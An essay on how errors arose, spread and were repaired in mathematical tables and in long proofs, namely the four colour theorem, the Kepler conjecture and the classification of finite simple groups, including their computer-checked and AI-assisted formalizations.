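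Printing added errors to correct work. Babbage had readers compare the proofs of his logarithms, number by number, with three published tables, and then compare the corrected proofs with three tables again. Readers still found 32 errors in the last sheets before the printer cast solid metal plates, and further comparisons found eight more in proofs from the plates. De Prony's office planned a stricter routine, in which two teams would each check two copies of every page, and the printer would start again unless all four carried the same corrections. Roegel could not establish how far anyone followed it, and the tables never appeared in full.

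Published corrections could also contain errors. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 listed 19 errors in Taylor's tables but gave one angle incorrectly. The next year's volume corrected the degrees but introduced a mistake in the seconds, which required a third notice to fix.

### When twenty tables share one mistake

Readers often tested a table by comparing it with others, on the assumption that separate authors would not make the same mistakes. When the national survey of Ireland needed accurate logarithms, a comparison of existing tables revealed six errors that several shared. Further searching found the same six in 13 sets published in London between 1633 and 1822, in six from continental cities, and in a Chinese set that gave no sign of a European source. Lardner traces the errors to a table that Adriaan Vlacq published at Gouda in 1628, so agreement among the 20 sets was not independent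 evidence that they were correct.

One of the errors affected two neighbouring logarithms in Vlacq's table. Their last five digits should have been 35475 and 10836, but the table has 35875 and 10436. Lardner thinks the type for the 4 and the 8 probably came loose during printing and went back in each other's places.

Sixteen later tables gave only seven decimal places, which left out both of these digits, but they were still wrong because their makers had rounded Vlacq's figures. The false 8 turned a final 35 into 36, and the false 4 turned a final 11 into 10. The copied error was also harder to find in these tables, because each of the two entries was wrong by one unit, which is difficult to tell from ordinary rounding. In Vlacq's ten-place table, the error would have produced a fourth difference of about 4,000.

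Correcting the original did not always stop an error from spreading. Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recalculated the 86 faulty pages of the *Opus Palatinum*, and his version appeared in 1607, but few existing copies received the new pages. Johann Schulze reprinted the faulty part in Berlin in 1778, using an uncorrected copy.

### The Mathematical Tables Project

The largest of these efforts, the Mathematical Tables Project, ran in New York from 1938 to 1946, just before electronic computers replaced human ones. It began as part of a US government programme to employ people during the Depression. The New Inquiry's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* puts its peak workforce at nearly 450 human computers, about twenty times as many as de Prony had. They produced 37 volumes, according to *Prehistory*, a history by the US standards agency NIST.

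The mathematician Gertrude Blanch directed the technical work. Her committee drew up a plan for each calculation, one group of computers carried it out, and another group checked for errors. Desk calculators were common, but most of the computers used pencil and paper because the programme's purpose was to employ as many people as possible. According to an account by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, few, if any, errors ever came to light in the published tables.

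That is a general judgment, not based on a count of errors, and it depends on how thoroughly later users looked for them. If it is roughly right, the project's tables were far more accurate than those in Lardner's survey, even though its workers were hired to relieve unemployment. The NSA account gives most of the credit to Blanch's meticulous organisation. A separate checking group could catch the computers' mistakes, but a wrong formula in the plan could have misled both groups, so the planners had to get the formulas right themselves.

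## The four colour theorem

A short proof of the four colour theorem failed, while a very long one survived many small errors. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England.

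### Two proofs that stood for eleven years

Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in an eight-page paper in 1879. He supposed that some maps need five colours, took the smallest of them, and tried to show that it could not exist. He needed to consider only maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner. Euler's formula implies that the countries in such a map have fewer than six neighbours on average, so at least one has five or fewer. Kempe removed that country, coloured the smaller map with four colours, and looked for a colour for the missing country.

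If the country has two or three neighbours, a colour is always free. Four neighbours may use all four colours. To free one, Kempe used what mathematicians now call a *Kempe chain*, which consists of all the countries that can be reached from a given one by passing only through countries of two chosen colours. Swapping the two colours throughout a chain leaves the colouring valid. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the country. If the red neighbour's red–green chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping its colours turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If it does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue neighbour's blue–yellow chain then can't reach the yellow neighbour, so swapping that chain's colours frees blue.

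With five neighbours, the hardest case needs two swaps. Suppose the neighbours are blue, red, yellow, green and red, in that order, and that chains connect the blue neighbour to both the yellow and the green one. The blue–yellow chain separates the first red neighbour from the green one, so Kempe swapped red and green on the first red neighbour's side. The blue–green chain separates the other red neighbour from the yellow one, so he swapped red and yellow on that neighbour's side. Neither neighbour is red any more, so the missing country can be red.

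Either swap is valid by itself, but the two walls can cross, because both contain blue countries. The first swap may then turn some green countries in the blue–green wall red, leaving a gap that the second swap can spread through. If Kempe makes both swaps at once, a green country and the yellow one next to it may both turn red. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890. He also used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough, as Wilson (2016) explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*.

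Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof in 1880. It assumed that every map has a closed route along its borders that visits every corner exactly once. Two colours are then enough for the countries inside the route and two more for those outside. Julius Petersen pointed out in 1891 that the proof was incomplete, and in 1946 William Tutte found a map that has no such route. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that Kempe's and Tait's proofs each stood for 11 years.

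### What Appel and Haken did by hand

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a correct proof in 1976. They kept Kempe's plan but replaced the single country with five neighbours by larger groups of countries, called *configurations*. A configuration is *reducible* if it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every candidate for that smallest map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

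To test whether a configuration is reducible, one can list the colourings of the ring of countries around it. George Birkhoff did this in 1913 for a group of four pentagons (countries with five sides) inside a ring of six countries. The ring has 31 essentially different colourings, of which 16 extend directly to the pentagons and the other 15 do so after Kempe swaps. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, and Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer output for one difficult configuration by hand would take about five years of full-time work. They did this part by computer, which took about 1,200 hours.

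They proved unavoidability by a method called *discharging*. Each country with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has +1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. In a map where every country has at least five sides, Euler's formula makes the total charge 12. Suppose such a map contains neither two adjacent pentagons nor a pentagon next to a hexagon. Each pentagon's five neighbours then have at least seven sides, and the pentagon can give each of them one fifth of its charge, which leaves it with zero. A heptagon could become positive only with six pentagons around it, and two of those would have to be adjacent. Larger countries also stay negative, so the total cannot be 12, and every map whose countries all have at least five sides must contain one of the two pairs.

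Appel and Haken needed 487 rules for moving charge. They had used a program in earlier versions, but they changed the method so much near the end that they carried out the final version by hand. This meant working through about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries with positive charge. One person wrote each section, and two others read it for mistakes. Appel's daughter Laurel then spent a month checking the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 more mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but about 50 herself, with the rest taking five days to correct.

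Appel and Haken suggested their own referees, Frank Allaire for reducibility and Jean Mayer for discharging. Both were experts, and Allaire was close to finishing a rival proof. Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going through the argument with Mayer. This probably made the check more thorough but less independent, since an author who explains each step can pass on his own oversights.

### The errors that later readers found

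The errors that readers found in Appel and Haken's proof after publication were mainly in the part done by hand, although many mathematicians had suspected an error in the computer printouts when Haken lectured on the proof in 1976. Morris Hirsch summarises Appel and Haken's 1986 account of the errors in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, a collection of replies by Michael Atiyah and others. By 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, had independently checked about 40% of 400 key pages and corrected 15 errors. In 1984 S. Saeki found another, which required a small change to one diagram and its checklist.

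Schmidt found about one error in every 11 pages he checked. If the other 240 pages had errors at the same rate, they contained about 22 more. Schmidt may also have missed some in his own share. Wilson regards only one of the errors Schmidt found as significant. Haken took two weeks to correct it, and it probably led to a rumour in the early 1980s that the proof had collapsed.

Appel and Haken answered the rumour in "The four color proof suffices" (1986), which explained the error and their methods. Their book *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable* (1989) corrected all the errors known by then and printed the supplementary pages, previously available only on microfiche. But according to Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), apparently nobody has ever fully and independently checked the discharging rules.

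### Whether the proof could absorb its errors

Appel and Haken argued that such errors did not threaten the theorem. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, they could replace it with others, and their 1986 article described an "error correction routine" for doing so. Haken spoke of the proof's "incredible stability", and he and Appel believed they had, in effect, thousands of proofs.

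There is good evidence for part of this. While building the set, they abandoned any configuration that took too long to test and usually found substitutes easily. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997) examined 15,165 configurations of a plausible kind and proved 93% of them reducible. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proved that the number of separate places where a map can be reduced grows in proportion to the map's size. Reducible configurations are so common that losing a few should do little harm.

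But this argument covers only local errors. A mistake in a general lemma could affect hundreds of configurations at once, and any substitutes proved with the same lemma could have the same flaw. Appel and Haken's method had at least two places where this could happen. A configuration can wrap around and meet itself, which caused them much trouble. Some reducibility tests also replace part of the map with a smaller piece, which must not create a country that borders itself. Robertson and colleagues considered the general form of this test "highly complicated and dangerous".

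The record of repairs is also fairly short. Appel and Haken reported that they had repaired every error found after publication within two weeks. If one error in ten were beyond repair, there would still be almost a one in five chance of 16 successful repairs in a row. The 50 or so corrections made in 1976 are further evidence that errors in the proof can be repaired, but they could repair only the errors that somebody had found. Hirsch doubted whether the theorem was yet proved in the same sense as older theorems with ordinary proofs.

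Even so, Appel and Haken's proof withstood errors far better than Kempe's. It ran to 135 printed pages and 400 on microfiche, with at least 16 errors. Kempe's eight pages had one serious error, which took 86 years to repair after Heawood discovered it. Kempe had no alternative to his pentagon argument, because some maps have no country with fewer than five sides. His error was also hard to see, because the two swaps each looked correct when checked separately.

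A computer-assisted argument can be just as fragile. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration was reducible by Kempe swaps alone. Heinrich Heesch, who had invented discharging, recognised it from his list of reducible configurations. Shimamoto asked for a new test anyway, and a 26-hour computer run showed that it was not reducible in that way. The proof failed, whereas the same mistake in Appel and Haken's list would have removed only one configuration out of 1,482.

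### The 1997 proof

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof and gave up after a week. To test reducibility, they would have had to type in descriptions of some 1,400 configurations, and they were more worried about the discharging. They spent a year developing their own proof with the same general approach, using 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules.

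They could have used only 609 configurations by allowing the more dangerous reducibility test, but preferred a longer list with a safety check simple enough to do by hand. They wrote the longest part of the unavoidability argument, about 13,000 lines, in machine-readable form. A 1990s workstation took about 20 minutes to check these lines and three hours to check reducibility. The programs and data are available with two supplements, *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014) and *Discharging cartwheels* (2014).

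This removed the need to trust thousands of cases checked by hand, but readers still had to trust the programs. The four conceded, in a passage quoted in *Passages of Proof*, that verifying a program is much harder than checking a proof of the same length. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, therefore wrote his own programs in another language and ran them on two kinds of processor, and the results agreed. This is a much better check than rerunning the original code, which, as Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof*, cannot reveal a programmer's mistake. But Fijavž's programs tested only the two computer-checked statements, not the written argument that connects them to the theorem. That argument included a "folklore" lemma about how a configuration fits into a larger map, whose proof the four omitted as straightforward but lengthy.

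### Gonthier's formalization

In a draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed removing the programs from the list by combining a single run of a program with a machine-checked proof that the theorem is true if the program returns yes. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, began in 2000 by proving part of the 1997 code correct. But he could not be sure that his formal description of what the code should do was right, so he formalized the whole proof in the proof assistant Coq, finishing in 2005.

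Gonthier kept the 633 configurations. Formalizing the reducibility part took only a few months of part-time work, but formalizing the geometry that mathematicians usually get from pictures took a few years. Gonthier also avoided the folklore lemma by proving that, under conditions the program could check, finding the inner part of a configuration guarantees that the whole configuration fits into the map.

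The formal proof has about 60,000 lines. Gonthier's report, *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, explains that a reader needs to check only about 30 lines that define maps and colourings and about 200 that define the real numbers. A mistake in those definitions could still make the formal statement differ from the intended theorem, but the reader has far fewer lines to search for one. The reader must also trust Coq, the compiler and the computer. Proof assistants have had faults, but many other users test these tools on unrelated work.

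| Proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | What a reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,482 | 487 | Thousands of cases checked by hand, the programs, the written argument |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | 32 | The programs, the written argument |
| Gonthier, 2005 | 633 | 32 | About 230 lines of definitions, Coq |

For their stronger theorem of 2026, Inoue and colleagues went back to ordinary programs. They use over 8,200 configurations, and their C++ code handles more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods by sorting them into groups. All the checks take a couple of hours on a 256-core computer. A formal proof would need a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries, so they rely on readers to compare the code with the written algorithms. They also asked Google's language model Gemini to check both, but do not treat its approval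 as a guarantee.

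## The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. This arrangement, the *face-centred cubic packing*, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Johannes Kepler stated the conjecture in 1611. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with about 250 pages of text and far more computer code than the four colour theorem needed. Twelve referees worked on the proof for years and found no serious error, but they could not certify it. Hales and others later found a gap in the text when they began rewriting the proof for a proof assistant.

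### From infinitely many balls to a finite list

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so its density depends on infinitely many variables. One way to handle this is to divide space into cells, one for each ball, and prove that no cell is too small. A ball's *Voronoi cell* contains every point closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. Bounding the size of each Voronoi cell works for discs in a plane but not for balls. If the balls have radius 1, every cell in the face-centred cubic packing has a volume of about 5.66, but twelve balls can surround another so tightly that its cell is a regular dodecahedron with a volume of about 5.55. Regular dodecahedra can't fill space, so larger cells nearby must compensate for the small ones. Bounding each cell separately ignores this, so the best upper bound it can give on the density is about 75.5%.

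In 1953 the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth proposed averaging over groups of up to 13 cells, and later suggested using a computer. Hales designed a different partition, in which each ball sits in a star-shaped region with a numerical score. If no star scores higher than those in the face-centred cubic packing, the conjecture follows. A star depends only on the balls near its centre, which reduces the problem to one with nearly 150 variables (Hales 1998, *An overview of the Kepler conjecture*).

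Hales assumed, for contradiction, that some star scores too high. He projected the centres of the nearby balls onto a sphere and joined those that were close together, which gives a planar graph. The written part of the proof shows that this graph must be *tame*, meaning that it satisfies a long list of conditions, and a program found about 5,000 graphs that might be tame. One of them, the pentahedral prism, comes so close to the limit that Ferguson treated it separately. The University Record's *Hales solves oldest problem in discrete geometry* describes his work.

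For each remaining graph, the distances and angles between the balls must satisfy many inequalities, and the aim is to show that no arrangement satisfies them all. This is hard when the inequalities are nonlinear, so the programs replaced each nonlinear quantity with a new variable. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which is impossible. Treating x and y as unrelated only makes the conditions easier to satisfy, so if the simplified problem has no solution, neither does the original. The 1998 proof used nearly 100,000 of these simplified problems, which are called *linear programs*.

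The proof also needed about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, most with up to six variables because a tetrahedron has six edges. Hales and Ferguson proved these with *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, it can be used to show that x − arctan x is positive for all x from 1 to 2. Over this range, arctan x lies between 0.785 and 1.108, so the difference lies between −0.108 and 1.215, which does not prove that it is positive. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives lower limits of 0.017 and 0.392 for the two halves, so the difference is positive everywhere. With six variables the number of pieces can become enormous, and the calculations took about 2,000 hours on the workstations of the time, according to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013).

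Errors in the list of graphs matter only if they omit a graph, because the missing graph could be a counterexample that nobody ruled out. An extra graph only adds some computing time.

### Hsiang's earlier proof

The referees had reason to be careful. Wu-Yi Hsiang, of the University of California, Berkeley, had circulated a proof in 1991 and published it in 1993 as a 93-page journal paper that extended Fejes Tóth's approach. In *The status of the kepler conjecture*, Hales (1994) responded with explicit counterexamples to Hsiang's argument. Such a counterexample shows that a claim the proof relies on is false in a particular case, but it doesn't disprove the conjecture. Other people can check it without following the rest of the proof.

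Other specialists agreed with Hales. John Conway and Neil Sloane reported serious flaws, and Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, wrote that most of the work remained to be done. Hsiang stood by his paper, according to the National Academies. He published a rejoinder in 1995 and a book on the proof in 2002.

### What twelve referees could check

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, invited Hales to submit his proof in 1998. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports an account of the refereeing given by Robert MacPherson, one of the journal's editors. The journal held a conference to start the process, and a panel of 12 experts under Gábor Fejes Tóth began work in 1999, whereas most papers have one to three referees. The editors hoped that a complete verification would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs, but MacPherson said, "We failed."

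Much of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The referees checked many assertions in detail, ran some computer experiments, and found the assertions essentially correct in every case they tested. But they could not check all the code. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) say in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the referees only glanced at the program of over 2,000 lines that listed the tame graphs.

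In 2002 or 2003 (accounts differ), Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify it in the future either.

The 99% was a judgment, not a calculation, and checking a large sample could not raise it to certainty. If one of the thousand inequalities were false, referees who checked 300 of them at random, without making any mistakes, would still miss it 70% of the time. The referees had to rule out an error in every step, whereas Hsiang's critics needed only one counterexample to a step he relied on.

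The proof's structure made this harder. The editors of the journal that published the full version noted that the inequalities had "little internal structure", so confirming one gave little reason to trust the next. MacPherson quoted Ian Stewart, who compared the proof to a telephone directory and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace*.

The amount of code was another obstacle. Hales's programs had well over 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson's had 137,000, although many of those were copies. The 1997 proof of the four colour theorem used fewer than 3,000. Hales and Ferguson had written separate programs for the inequalities and compared them, which was a good way to catch programming mistakes. But both programs used the same algorithms, so the comparison could have missed a flaw in the method.

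The manuscript was also difficult to read. Hales and Ferguson had written the papers over five years and changed some basic definitions along the way without starting again. MacPherson wondered whether the referees would have reached a definite answer if the manuscript had been clearer from the start.

The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales submitted it. The *Annals* had planned to print a warning with the paper but left it out, according to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*. The journal also adopted a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, published on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of such a proof in the usual way, but for the computer part they may examine only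 the precautions against error, such as readable code and repeated calculations.

### The gap in the text

In January 2003, Hales announced the Flyspeck project, which aimed to formalize the whole proof, both text and programs, so that nobody would have to rely on the referees. In *Introduction to the Flyspeck Project*, Hales (2006) considered the proof a natural choice because it used relatively few results from elsewhere. The first stage was to write a *blueprint*, a much more detailed version of the text, and this work exposed the most significant error yet found in the original proof.

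The error was in an argument about the regions into which the graph divides the sphere. The proof needed a bound for each region, and Hales wanted to assume that every region's boundary was a simple polygon, meaning a single closed loop that does not touch itself. But a region can contain an island, such as a triangle of three balls with no edge connecting it to the rest. Hales slid the island around the sphere, without changing its shape, until one of its balls was close enough to an outside ball for an edge to join them. The slide does not change the quantities in the bound, so a proof for the new arrangement also covers the old one.

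The original argument did not cover one way the slide might fail. A ball w in the island might run into a ball v on the far side of an existing edge. The island would then be stuck but still unconnected, because a new edge from w to v would cross the existing one, which the rules do not allow.

The 2009 paper fills the gap by proving that this cannot happen. Suppose that v and w touch, so their centres are 2 apart, and that an edge passes between them, through the triangle formed by v, w and the centre of the sphere. An edge at most 2.91 long cannot fit, because v and w would have to be more than 2 apart. That leaves only special edges, which are at most 3.2 long. The paper divides these into four cases by how many cross the triangle and whether they share an endpoint.

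In the first case, two edges cross the triangle and have no endpoint in common. Their endpoints are at least 2 from each corner of the triangle, because balls can't overlap. Half an edge is at most 1.6 long, so by Pythagoras's theorem every point on it is at least √(2² − 1.6²) = 1.2 from each corner. Both crossing points therefore lie in a region less than 1.044 across in the middle of the triangle. But further lemmas show that two such edges can't come that close together, so this case is impossible. The other three cases also end in contradictions, and the whole repair is about 13 pages long.

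The error was therefore repairable, and it had stood for about ten years. It was in the written argument, although most of the doubts about the proof concerned the computer part. Most of the known errors in Appel and Haken's proof were also in the part done by hand. Hales and his colleagues found the gap by writing out the argument in more detail, when the formalization of the text had barely begun.

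### Smaller errors in the text and code

The 2009 paper also lists a little over 40 corrections to the 269 published pages, or about one for every six pages. Many are misprints, such as "start" for "star", but others affect the mathematics. One constant was ten times too large, 0.2274 instead of 0.02274, and the published version omitted two others. One term had two conflicting definitions five pages apart. A lemma relied on a bound that did not follow from the theorem cited for it, and the repair required a new argument and several more computer calculations.

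Cambridge University Press, which published the formal proof, says that the referees had checked many parts carefully and found no errors. They may have ignored misprints, but they evidently also missed some mathematical mistakes. Their 99% certainty was a reasonable estimate of the chance that the approach would work, but far too high for the chance that every argument in the text was complete.

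The list of graphs was more reliable. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the program that produced it in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that the new version could not miss a tame graph. The original list had 5,128 entries, and they found that at most 2,771 different graphs were needed. The rest were duplicates or were not tame, so including them did not invalidate the proof.

The formalization later uncovered a bug in the original program, in a shortcut that used symmetry to save time. The 1998 calculation never ran the faulty lines, so its output was correct. But the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the blueprint. If it had left out graphs in 1998, the proof would have had a gap that the referees would probably have missed, since they barely looked at this program.

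### The formal proof

The formal proof does not follow the original text closely. As Hales revised the text, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that he rebuilt the proof around a simpler way of dividing space, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. The change made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations.

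| Part of the proof | 1998 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs on the list | 5,128 | 18,762 |
| Linear programs | Nearly 100,000 | 43,078 |
| Nonlinear inequalities | About 1,000 | Nearly 1,000, split into over 23,000 pieces |

The Flyspeck team announced the project's completion on 10 August 2014, and the official paper appeared in *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* in 2017. Hales estimates that the project took 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of proof scripts, the instructions a proof assistant uses to construct a proof. These expand into billions of elementary inferences, according to a mailing-list notice signed Mark. Even at Shanks's rate of one error per 100,000 steps, a person would make about 10,000 errors in a billion steps.

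The team corrected hundreds of small errors during the formalization. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) counts only one major correction. Because the team had replaced so much of the proof, Hales and colleagues do not claim to have verified the original text or its programs. But the formal proof uses a new partition of space, a new list of graphs and an entirely new set of inequalities, so the theorem does not depend on the details of the 1998 version.

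The final statement, which is short enough for a reader to check, is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that every sphere of radius r ≥ 1 contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of their centres. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. This bound approaches π/√18 as r grows.

Most of the formal proof is written in the proof assistant HOL Light, whose kernel has only a few hundred lines of code. Checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, and a second run on different computers at Radboud University gave identical results. Mark Adams also exported the main part of the proof to another proof assistant, HOL Zero, which accepted it.

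The classification of the graphs, however, remained in Isabelle. Members of the team translated its statement by hand into HOL Light, where it serves as an assumption. Hales calls this "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". A mistake in the translation would be a misformalization in the middle of the proof, and a reader who checked only the final statement would miss it. The translation involves no new mathematics, and both systems take their list of graphs from the same file, which reduces the risk. In 2018, experiments by Alexey Solovyev, who had verified the inequalities, suggested that HOL Light could itself check the classification in about 3,000 hours.

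## The classification of finite simple groups

Hales could rewrite the proof of the Kepler conjecture for a computer because he had written most of it himself. No one person wrote most of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. That proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Axiom, a company that develops AI systems for mathematics, published a formal proof of the whole theorem in October 2026. Its agents found errors in the old papers that readers had missed for up to forty years.

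### What the theorem states

A *group* is a collection of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone by one in the collection. For example, the rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. There are 24 of them, because any of the six faces can end up on top, in any of four positions.

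Many groups can be split into two smaller ones, much as 15 splits into 3 and 5. A *simple group* cannot. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, and by the Jordan–Hölder theorem they are the same ones however it is done. For example, the 24 rotations of a cube form a group that breaks down into three simple groups of two elements and one of three.

The classification states that every finite simple group is one of these:

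| Kind | How many | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic groups of prime order | One for each prime | The five rotations of a regular pentagon |
| Alternating groups | One for each number of objects from five up | The 60 even rearrangements of five objects |
| Groups of Lie type | 16 infinite families | PSL₂(7), a group of 168 elements built from matrices |
| Sporadic groups | 26 | The Monster, with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements |

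Émile Mathieu discovered the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and nobody found a sixth until Zvonimir Janko did in 1965. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted the Monster in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980. Discovering a new group can show that a list is incomplete, but showing that a list is complete requires a proof that no other groups exist, which takes up most of the 15,000 pages.

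### How the proof was divided up

In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed studying a simple group through its *involutions*, the elements that undo themselves when repeated, such as a half turn. The *centralizer* of an involution consists of all the elements that commute with it, meaning that the two operations give the same result in either order. The centralizer is smaller than the whole group and often reveals a great deal about the group.

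This method needs at least one involution, and a group with an odd number of elements has none. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved the *odd order theorem* in 255 pages. It states that every group with an odd number of elements breaks down into cyclic groups of prime order. Every finite simple group other than the cyclic groups of prime order therefore has an even number of elements, and so contains an involution.

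Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for the rest in 1972. Much of the work used proof by contradiction, supposing that some simple group was missing from the list and studying the smallest such group. All the simple groups inside it would then be on the list, so authors could use known facts about them. This saved a great deal of work but made the papers depend on one another, so a group missing from one author's list could undermine another author's argument. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Axiom's project, points out that authors also left out conditions that seemed obvious to them. Each paper could look correct by itself while the connections between them went unchecked.

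### Gaps that readers found

Thompson made an error of this kind in a series of papers listing the simple groups whose local subgroups, an important class of subgroups, are all solvable, meaning that they break down entirely into cyclic groups. In the last paper, *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI* (1974), he admitted that his earlier work on one case was faulty. He had missed the group ²F₄(2) and its simple subgroup of 17,971,200 elements, which contains half the elements of the full group.

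Thompson's main theorem was false as first stated because its list omitted a group. He filled the gap in the proof and added the missing group, and nothing else in the earlier papers had to change. An omission like this is hard to notice because every group on the list belongs there.

Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one large case was still unproved. It concerned the *quasithin* groups, which roughly resemble the smaller groups of Lie type over finite fields whose size is a power of two. Gorenstein believed that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with them, but Mason's manuscript was unfinished and never published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved the quasithin case in 2004, in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages.

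The gap had lasted 21 years, during which many mathematicians used the classification as a theorem. The result held, but the repair was more than twice as long as Appel and Haken's whole proof of the four colour theorem, including the microfiche.

Another gap came to light soon afterwards, and Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon repaired it in 2008 (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, *FORMATHEORIA*, 2026). Earlier authors had left out a case in which a centralizer contains a particular enlarged version of the Mathieu group M₂₂. Like Thompson's missing group and the quasithin case, this was an omission that a reader checking the printed steps one at a time could easily overlook.

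Since the 1990s a smaller group of mathematicians has been publishing a more orderly *second-generation* proof in a long series of books. This proof has errors too. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) thank 18 people by name, including Thompson, for finding some of them. The first entry corrects a reference to the wrong book, so the number of entries would be a poor measure of how many mathematical errors the proof contained.

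### Aschbacher's argument

In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, Aschbacher (2005) wrote that it is impossible to write out a very long and complicated argument without errors, and asked whether such a "proof" is really a proof. He thought the chance of an error somewhere in the classification was practically one, but the chance that any particular error could not easily be corrected was practically zero. He concluded that the theorem was almost certainly true, and expected confidence in it to grow as mathematicians absorbed the proof.

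This argument weakens as the number of errors grows. If there are N errors, each with an independent chance q of being beyond repair, the chance that all can be repaired is about e^(−Nq). Schmidt found one error in every 11 pages of Appel and Haken's proof, and the published text on the Kepler conjecture needed a correction about every six pages. At those rates, 15,000 pages would contain between 1,400 and 2,500 errors. With 2,000 errors and a q of one in 1,000, the chance that all could be repaired would be about 14%. For a 90% chance, q would have to be about one in 19,000.

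Most of the errors would be misprints, for which q is close to zero, so the few serious ones matter far more. By 2005, mathematicians had repaired every known gap, but the quasithin case had been hard to correct. Independence is also doubtful, as it was for Appel and Haken's configurations, because many papers can rely on the same false statement. Aschbacher knew the subject as well as anyone, but he was estimating the number and seriousness of undiscovered errors before formalization made it possible to look for them.

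### Formal proofs of the odd order theorem

Georges Gonthier, who had formalized the four colour theorem, led the first attempt to formalize a major part of the classification. In 2012, after six years, his team completed a formal proof of the odd order theorem in Coq (since renamed Rocq). The team worked from two later books, one by Helmut Bender and George Glauberman and one by Thomas Peterfalvi, which together present the proof more systematically than Feit and Thompson's original paper.

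AI agents wrote two more formal proofs from the same books in 2026, both in Lean. Ishida (2026) completed one, in *odd-order*, on 15 July. The other was part of FormaTheoria, a project led from Tsinghua University by Nie and colleagues. That project went on to several more theorems needed for the classification.

| Formal proof | Proof assistant | Lines of code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonthier's team, 2012 | Coq | 40,549, or about 150,000 with libraries | Six years |
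| Ishida, 2026 | Lean | About 841,000, including related books | Not stated |
| Nie and colleagues, 2026 | Lean | 626,021 for this theorem | Part of a seven-month project |

The newer proofs have longer code but do not necessarily contain more mathematics. Agents tend to produce many small helper results, and in one section FormaTheoria has eighty times as many named theorems and definitions as the Coq version. FormaTheoria's proof also takes a partly different route, replacing one of the main tools in Bender and Glauberman's book with an older theorem of Glauberman's.

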